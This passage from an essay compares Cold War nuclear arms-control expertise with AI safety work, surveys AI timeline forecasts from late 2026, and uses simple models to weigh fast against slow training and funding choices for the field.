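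Nunn had been to Moscow after the coup and was already worried, so the study probably affected what the senators proposed more than whether they acted. The study was ready in time because the centre already employed people who understood nuclear weapons. Paul Doty had founded the centre in 1973, while his Soviet-American group was still meeting. The cooperation that followed in the 1990s was less successful overall. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of the expert networks behind it, notes that many joint programmes eventually faltered.

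| What people built | Agreement or law that used it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and the president's science committee, 1957 | Partial test ban, 1963 | 6 years |
| The theory in *Strategy and Arms Control*, 1961 | ABM treaty, 1972 | 11 years |
| Doty's centre at Harvard, 1973 | Nunn-Lugar programme, 1991 | 18 years |
| Vela seismology, 1959 | Full test ban treaty, 1996 | 37 years |

These delays are much longer than the lead times. People were doing useful work within months or a few years, then spent most of each delay waiting for leaders who wanted an agreement. The table leaves out expertise that governments never used, so the typical delay was probably longer.

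An institution that waits so long can lose its support. President Nixon abolished the science advisory committee in 1973, after some of its members publicly opposed his plans. In April 1999 the State Department absorbed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, largely because Senator Jesse Helms demanded it. Many specialists kept their jobs, which makes the loss of expertise hard to measure. But arms control no longer had an agency whose director could by law advise the president directly. That October the Senate rejected the full test ban. The vote was mostly along party lines, so an independent agency might not have changed it.

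### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several people have compared these experts with those who work on AI. The EA Forum's page on *The emergence of cooperation* recommends Adler's article because the scientists and strategists he described were "in many ways similar to the EA community". Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, used Adler's work in a 2019 article on military AI and concluded that organised communities of experts can help bring about arms control. Chinese and Western AI scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 also made the comparison, in a joint statement that credited scientific and governmental coordination with helping to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War.

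Their meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, began in 2023 and are the closest thing AI has to Pugwash. They involve far fewer safety specialists than the long series of Cold War conferences did. Evangelista points out that Americans and Chinese have many more ordinary contacts than Americans and Soviets had, so a meeting of scientists is less special. He leaves open whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access to their leaders that Soviet scientists had. If they don't, a conversation between two researchers may be less likely to reach anyone in power than it was in 1957, though it may be easier to arrange.

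During the Cold War, the people who understood nuclear weapons best worked for governments or held security clearances from them. Bethe could study secret test data because the president's advisers had asked him to. The people who best understand frontier AI mostly work for private companies, and some of them would lose money if a treaty slowed those companies down. A government that wants an AI version of Bethe's panel has to hire from the labs or ask them for help, and then decide how far to trust their advice.

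AI also changes faster. An underground bomb test in 1972 produced the same kinds of seismic waves as Rainier had in 1957, so seismologists could spend ten years learning to recognise them. Someone who spends ten years learning to detect one method of training AI may find that no company uses it any more. Arms control theory lasted better, because Schelling's point about surprise attacks didn't depend on a particular missile. Theories about what rival governments or companies have to fear from each other could also last.

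Checking an AI treaty would probably be harder than checking a test ban. A nuclear explosion sends waves through the Earth whether or not the country testing it cooperates. A foreign government can often find a large data centre by its electricity use, but nobody can tell from outside whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Negotiators would need something like the inspections that Khrushchev refused, and these would take place in buildings full of trade secrets.

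In a 2023 study of what nuclear verification can teach about AI treaties, Mauricio Baker is fairly hopeful that these problems are manageable if people prepare. He recommends developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and building a partial verification system before governments have agreed on a treaty. Vela took most of a decade to reach the standard that American negotiators wanted in 1963, and by then they had settled for a weaker treaty. If engineers start working on ways to check AI chips only when leaders are ready to negotiate, they could also finish too late.

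## How short timelines change the payoff

American seismologists had most of a decade to learn to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. People who start training in AI safety at the end of 2026 may have anywhere from a year or two to several decades before the chance to influence AI is gone, depending on which forecasters are right. Which kinds of training are worth starting depends heavily on how much time there is.

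### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group, forecasts one of the shortest timelines. Its November *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. It defines this roughly as AI that a company would rather have working alone than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down much.

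Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) says the institute's definition requires AI to outperform the top 10% of experts in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

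In late July, the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 for a "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March, Ord gave a median of 2038 for "transformative AI", which could take over the world if its goals were wrong and would double the speed of scientific and technological progress.

AI companies mostly announce targets. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though Sam Altman added that the company might completely fail at this. The Random Archivist's blog post *2027* says Anthropic considers it plausible for AI to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. In October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his preferred year for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to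 2027. People at these companies know more than outsiders about unreleased models, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

### Why the dates differ

Forecasts differ in large part because they predict different things. An AI that can replace a lab's researchers might still be unable to do most lawyers' work, or might cost too much. Even small changes in wording can matter. In a December 2024 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the people who ran the survey couldn't fully explain the 56-year gap.

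Some forecasts are also older than they look. AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey in May, six months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR's report was the biggest reason Lifland and his colleagues changed their minds. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's forecast, an acceleration as large as the one they inferred from the report had less than a 4% chance.

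Forecasters who use the same method can get different dates because they disagree about how useful AI is today. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) favoured a method based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI lets engineers at AI companies work. An uplift of 1 means no change, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo, whose estimates the AI Futures Project published in full, estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the remainder would double every five months, and that uplift would be 20 when AI could replace a company's software engineers. The remainder would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

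Anthropic's staff had estimated their uplift at 4, and starting from that value, the same calculation gives autumn 2027. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers about the lowest plausible value, it gives spring 2030.

The November forecast used several methods, with results ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of them use METR's findings or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds the forecast a little too confident. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

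Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He found that in real work inside AI companies, AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. The length of task that AI could handle at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than those benchmarks would predict. He adds that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the recent acceleration to rising spending, which can't keep rising at the same rate forever.

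Naam uses little data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published enough detail. His findings and METR's could both be right. AI could speed up research a great deal by doing thousands of short tasks while people still did the long ones. In that case, the disagreement is about how much longer people will have to do the long tasks.

Most forecasts of recent AI progress were too slow, which gives some reason to distrust the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts expected somewhat slower progress. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they predicted would take six months tended to take between six and 18.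 But a forecaster who was wrong about those 18 months may still be right that the last steps to AGI will take decades.

The short forecasts have also changed a lot. In January 2026 HotNews.ro reported that Kokotajlo's group had pushed its date for autonomous coding back from 2027 to the early 2030s. By April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher went from about 2030 to 2027. A student who chose a five-year doctorate in January because of the group's forecast would have had good reason to reconsider by the end of the year.

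Mowshowitz notes that the point of no return, after which people's decisions can't change the outcome, needn't coincide with any particular advance in AI. Once AI can do all the research, a researcher might have little to add, but an official who can order a company to stop would still be useful. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord suggested another reason for delay. Even a superintelligent AI might begin like a brilliant graduate and need six months to 20 years, depending on the job, to learn what senior people know.

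### A simple model of the payoff

A simple model can illustrate how these dates affect the value of training. Suppose the critical period is a single moment, and that the chance of it arriving is the same each year. Call this yearly rate h. Training takes L years, and after that the trainee's skill depreciates at a rate d. If the moment comes before she finishes, her training was useless. The share of her initial skill that she can expect to have at the critical moment is:

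h/(h + d) × e^(−hL)

The first part is the average share of her skill that remains at the critical moment if she finishes in time. The second part, e^(−hL), is the chance that she finishes in time. The value of h is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the forecast's median number of years until the critical moment.

Nobody has measured d for AI safety skills. With d = 0.15, she loses about 14% of her skill a year, and the results are:

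| Median time until the critical moment | One-year programme | Five-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 10 years | 0.29 | 0.22 |

If the median is two years, someone on the one-year programme has a 71% chance of finishing in time, and someone on the five-year programme has an 18% chance. Either of them, if she finishes in time, would have on average about 70% of her skill left when the critical period begins. If the median is ten years, the chances of finishing in time rise to 93% for the one-year programme and 71% for the five-year programme, but the average skill left falls to about 32%. Short timelines therefore favour fast programmes over slow ones.

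The five-year programme might still be the better choice if it teaches enough. With a median of two years, it would have to produce four times as much initial skill as the one-year programme to be equally valuable. With a median of ten years, 1.3 times as much would be enough. A doctorate could easily teach someone 1.3 times as much as a year of courses and projects, but it is unlikely to teach them four times as much.

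A longer programme might also teach skills that last longer. Suppose a five-year programme teaches general research methods that depreciate at a rate of 0.05, and a one-year programme teaches techniques that depreciate at 0.30. If the median time until the critical period is ten years, the five-year programme has the higher payoff, at 0.41 compared with 0.17. If the median is two years, its payoff is still lower, at 0.15 compared with 0.38, because durable skills don't help someone who is still studying when the critical period arrives.

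### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the value of anything a trainee does before the critical moment. Someone who finishes training in 2028 could do nine years of useful research before a crisis in 2037, which would probably also keep her skills up to date. So the table wrongly shows a quick course as worth less when there is more time. Its comparison between fast and slow programmes is more reliable, because someone who finishes sooner also starts useful research sooner.

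Slow training programmes are more useful if the critical period is long. If the period lasts three years, a student starting a five-year course now can still contribute before it ends, as long as it doesn't begin in her first two years. With a median of two years until the period begins, she has a 50% chance of graduating before it ends, compared with an 18% chance of graduating before it begins.

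Trainees who train others matter more when timelines are longer. If the one-year programme's graduates recruit and train enough people to add 10% a year to the group's total skill, this offsets most of the depreciation. The programme's value then rises from 0.29 to 0.54 with a median timeline of ten years, but only from 0.49 to 0.62 with a median of two years.

The constant yearly rate is also unrealistic. Lifland and his colleagues forecast that 2027 will be much more dangerous than an average year. If it passes quietly, they will presumably conclude that there is more time than they thought. In the model, the rate would stay the same even after five quiet years.

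### An earlier and fuller model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, October 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some on research and some on influence, and invests the rest. Research includes skilled researchers as well as their findings. Influence is the ability to affect how companies develop AI, through personal contacts or laws. Influence loses half its value in about 2.8 years, while research loses only about 3% a year.

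Research and influence together determine "preparedness". The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. A little more work makes almost no difference when people are hardly prepared, helps a lot in the middle of the curve, and helps little near the top.

Cook and Corlouer then calculated which spending plan gave the best chance of success across all the possible arrival dates. For the rest of the 2020s, the best plans called for spending between 5% and 35% of the money a year, while funders at the time were spending at most 3%. The 35% rate was for a hard safety problem and a median arrival date of 2030. For a hard problem and a median of 2050, the best rate was only about 6.5%, because it was better to save until there was enough money to reach the steep part of the curve. The best plans usually beat simply spending the investment returns by only 5% to 15%,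 so a funder who got the timing a bit wrong would not lose much.

Advance warning helped more. If the funder learned six months ahead that AGI was coming and could spend 10% of the money in that time, the result improved by 36%. With a year's warning and 20% of the money, it improved by 56%. Surprisingly, the chance of a warning made it better to spend more before any warning came. One likely reason is that Cook and Corlouer assumed last-minute work would be more productive when it had more earlier work to build on, much as a surge of newcomers goes better with a larger cadre.

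A version in their appendix is closer to the choice between training people and doing direct work. The funder starts with capacity, such as people, skills and trust, which grows on its own by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%. The funder can let it grow or use it up on direct work, which they call "crunching". For example, an adviser who asks a minister for a favour uses up some of the minister's goodwill. The benefits of crunching fade within a few years, so it is best to do most of it around the time AGI is likely to arrive. With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan at first used no more than about 3% of capacity a year. With a median of 2030, it at first used 5% to 10%.

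These results depend on guesses. The main model has about 40 inputs, and Cook said he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". Some of the guesses soon looked bad. The inputs included Sam Bankman-Fried's $17 billion, more than half of the effective altruism movement's estimated wealth, a few weeks before his company FTX collapsed. Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and found that the best fixed spending rate was 4% to 6% a year, still higher than actual spending, though he ran only a few trials.

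Their shortest case is also no longer very short. Its median of 2030 was eight years away in 2022, and they gave AGI very little chance of arriving in the first few of those years. They wrote that a higher chance of early arrival would mean using more capacity immediately. If Lifland and his colleagues are right, the field should now be using far more than 10% of its capacity a year on direct work, although nobody seems to have rerun the model with the November forecast.

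### Whether to give up on slow projects

The simplest response to short timelines is to do direct work and avoid starting anything that takes more than a year or two. This makes sense for people who are confident that timelines are short and already have useful skills.

If those forecasts are wrong, though, the field could reach 2035 with few people who have had time to learn anything difficult. The position is also in some tension with itself, because Lifland and his colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If they get a pause, projects that looked too slow will have time to be worth doing again. A three-year pause would be long enough for a student to finish most of a doctorate, and an agreement would need trained inspectors.

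Ord argues for "broad timelines", meaning that people should take a wide range of dates seriously and prepare for all of them. Experts disagree too much for anyone to rule out most of the range, and many are very uncertain themselves. In March even Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that AI as good as top experts at nearly everything would arrive after 2050, although his median was 2030. Ord himself gave an 80% chance that the right date was between three and a hundred years away.

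Ord gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to write and publish before it has much effect. He saw a one in five chance that transformative AI would come sooner, so the risk of being too late removed only a fifth of the book's expected value. He once thought there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. With a median of two years until transformative AI, the book would lose 82% of its expected value under the simple model. Ord and the AI Futures Project could therefore agree on everything except when transformative AI will arrive and still give a young author opposite advice.

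Ord accepts that early scenarios deserve extra attention, because people are least prepared for them and few are working on them now. He thinks governments do too little about them, while people already working on AI risk may do too much. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it is still the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. He told Wiblin that different people should specialise in different dates, so that the field is ready for any of them. This is easier for individuals than dividing their time between dates, since some projects, such as writing a book, are of little use half-finished.

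Preparing for later dates also means preparing for a different world. By 2035 other companies may lead the field and China may have caught up in chips, so knowing today's companies and officials would help less. Ord also worries that if the predicted years pass without a disaster, the public may decide that those who warned about AI were wrong. A training organisation that raises money by telling donors that everything will be decided in 2027 could have trouble raising any in 2029.

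Ord made these arguments before METR's November report. A reader who finds that report convincing could use his method and still move a good deal of money and effort towards fast programmes.

Some people would rather prepare for later scenarios because they think early ones are hopeless. Mowshowitz hasn't seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the critical moment comes within two years and a 40% chance that it comes later. If an extra researcher would reduce the risk three times as much in the later case, she should prepare for that case, because 0.4 × 3 is twice 0.6 × 1.

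Cook and Corlouer found that betting on late AGI is rarely worthwhile. It made sense in an example where AGI would almost certainly go badly if it came immediately, but a few decades of preparation could reach the point where further work improves the odds fastest. For their usual inputs, they advised against it. They also found that betting on early AGI can make sense when influence is essential and quickly becomes expensive. Cotton-Barratt adds another reason not to wait, which is that later scenarios will attract many more workers.

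Betting on later scenarios requires a lot of confidence that nothing can help in the early ones. People who don't know how hard the safety problem is can't tell whether more work would achieve little or would soon start to make a large difference. Even if there isn't time to do enough research before the end of 2027, there may be time to persuade governments to slow AI development. So despair about early technical work is a better reason to move into policy than to start a long degree.

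### Schools, doctorates, career changes and institutes

The same simple model gives the chance that each kind of investment produces results before the critical moment. The lead times are rough assumptions. The seven years for school outreach covers two more years of school for a 16-year-old, four years of university and one year of training.

| Investment | Lead time | Median of 2 years | Median of 5 years | Median of 10 years |
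|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-career move | 1 year | 71% | 87% | 93% |
| New institute | 3 years | 35% | 66% | 81% |
| Doctorate | 5 years | 18% | 50% | 71% |
| School outreach | 7 years | 9% | 38% | 62% |

School outreach is the hardest to justify under short timelines. It could still be worthwhile for someone who expects AGI around 2040, particularly if teachers run it and it doesn't take experienced researchers away from other work. It should teach broad skills such as statistics rather than the workings of current models.

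The table undervalues doctorates because it doesn't count research done before graduation. A student who can do useful research after two years has a 50% chance of contributing in time even if the median forecast is two years. A doctorate therefore makes most sense if her supervisor will let her work on current models early and her university lets students take leave. If she already has an offer to do similar research at an AI safety organisation, the short forecasts are a strong reason to accept it. With a median of ten years, the choice is much closer, and she might reasonably prefer the doctorate if it teaches her to choose problems well.

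Mid-career moves do well under every forecast. An engineer or civil servant can often contribute within a year, and still has decades of work ahead if AGI comes late. Slow hiring can erase much of this advantage. If recruitment adds eight months to that year, the chance of contributing before AGI arrives falls from 71% to 56% when the median forecast for its arrival is two years away, but only from 93% to 89% when it is ten.

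A new institute has to find leaders, money, staff and access to models before it can do much. With a median timeline of two years, a funder would usually do better to expand an organisation that already has these. With more time, a new one can be worth far more than its first few years suggest. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. It had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. Ord didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they first met about ten years ago, and the field now has hundreds of specialists. Most new organisations won't grow like that.

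Timelines also affect where work is worthwhile. Ord told Wiblin that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if only two years were left, but could be the most important project of all if there were ten. A government that doesn't know how much time is left could start with a small team inside an existing agency. The team could test models within months and become a separate institute later if time allows.
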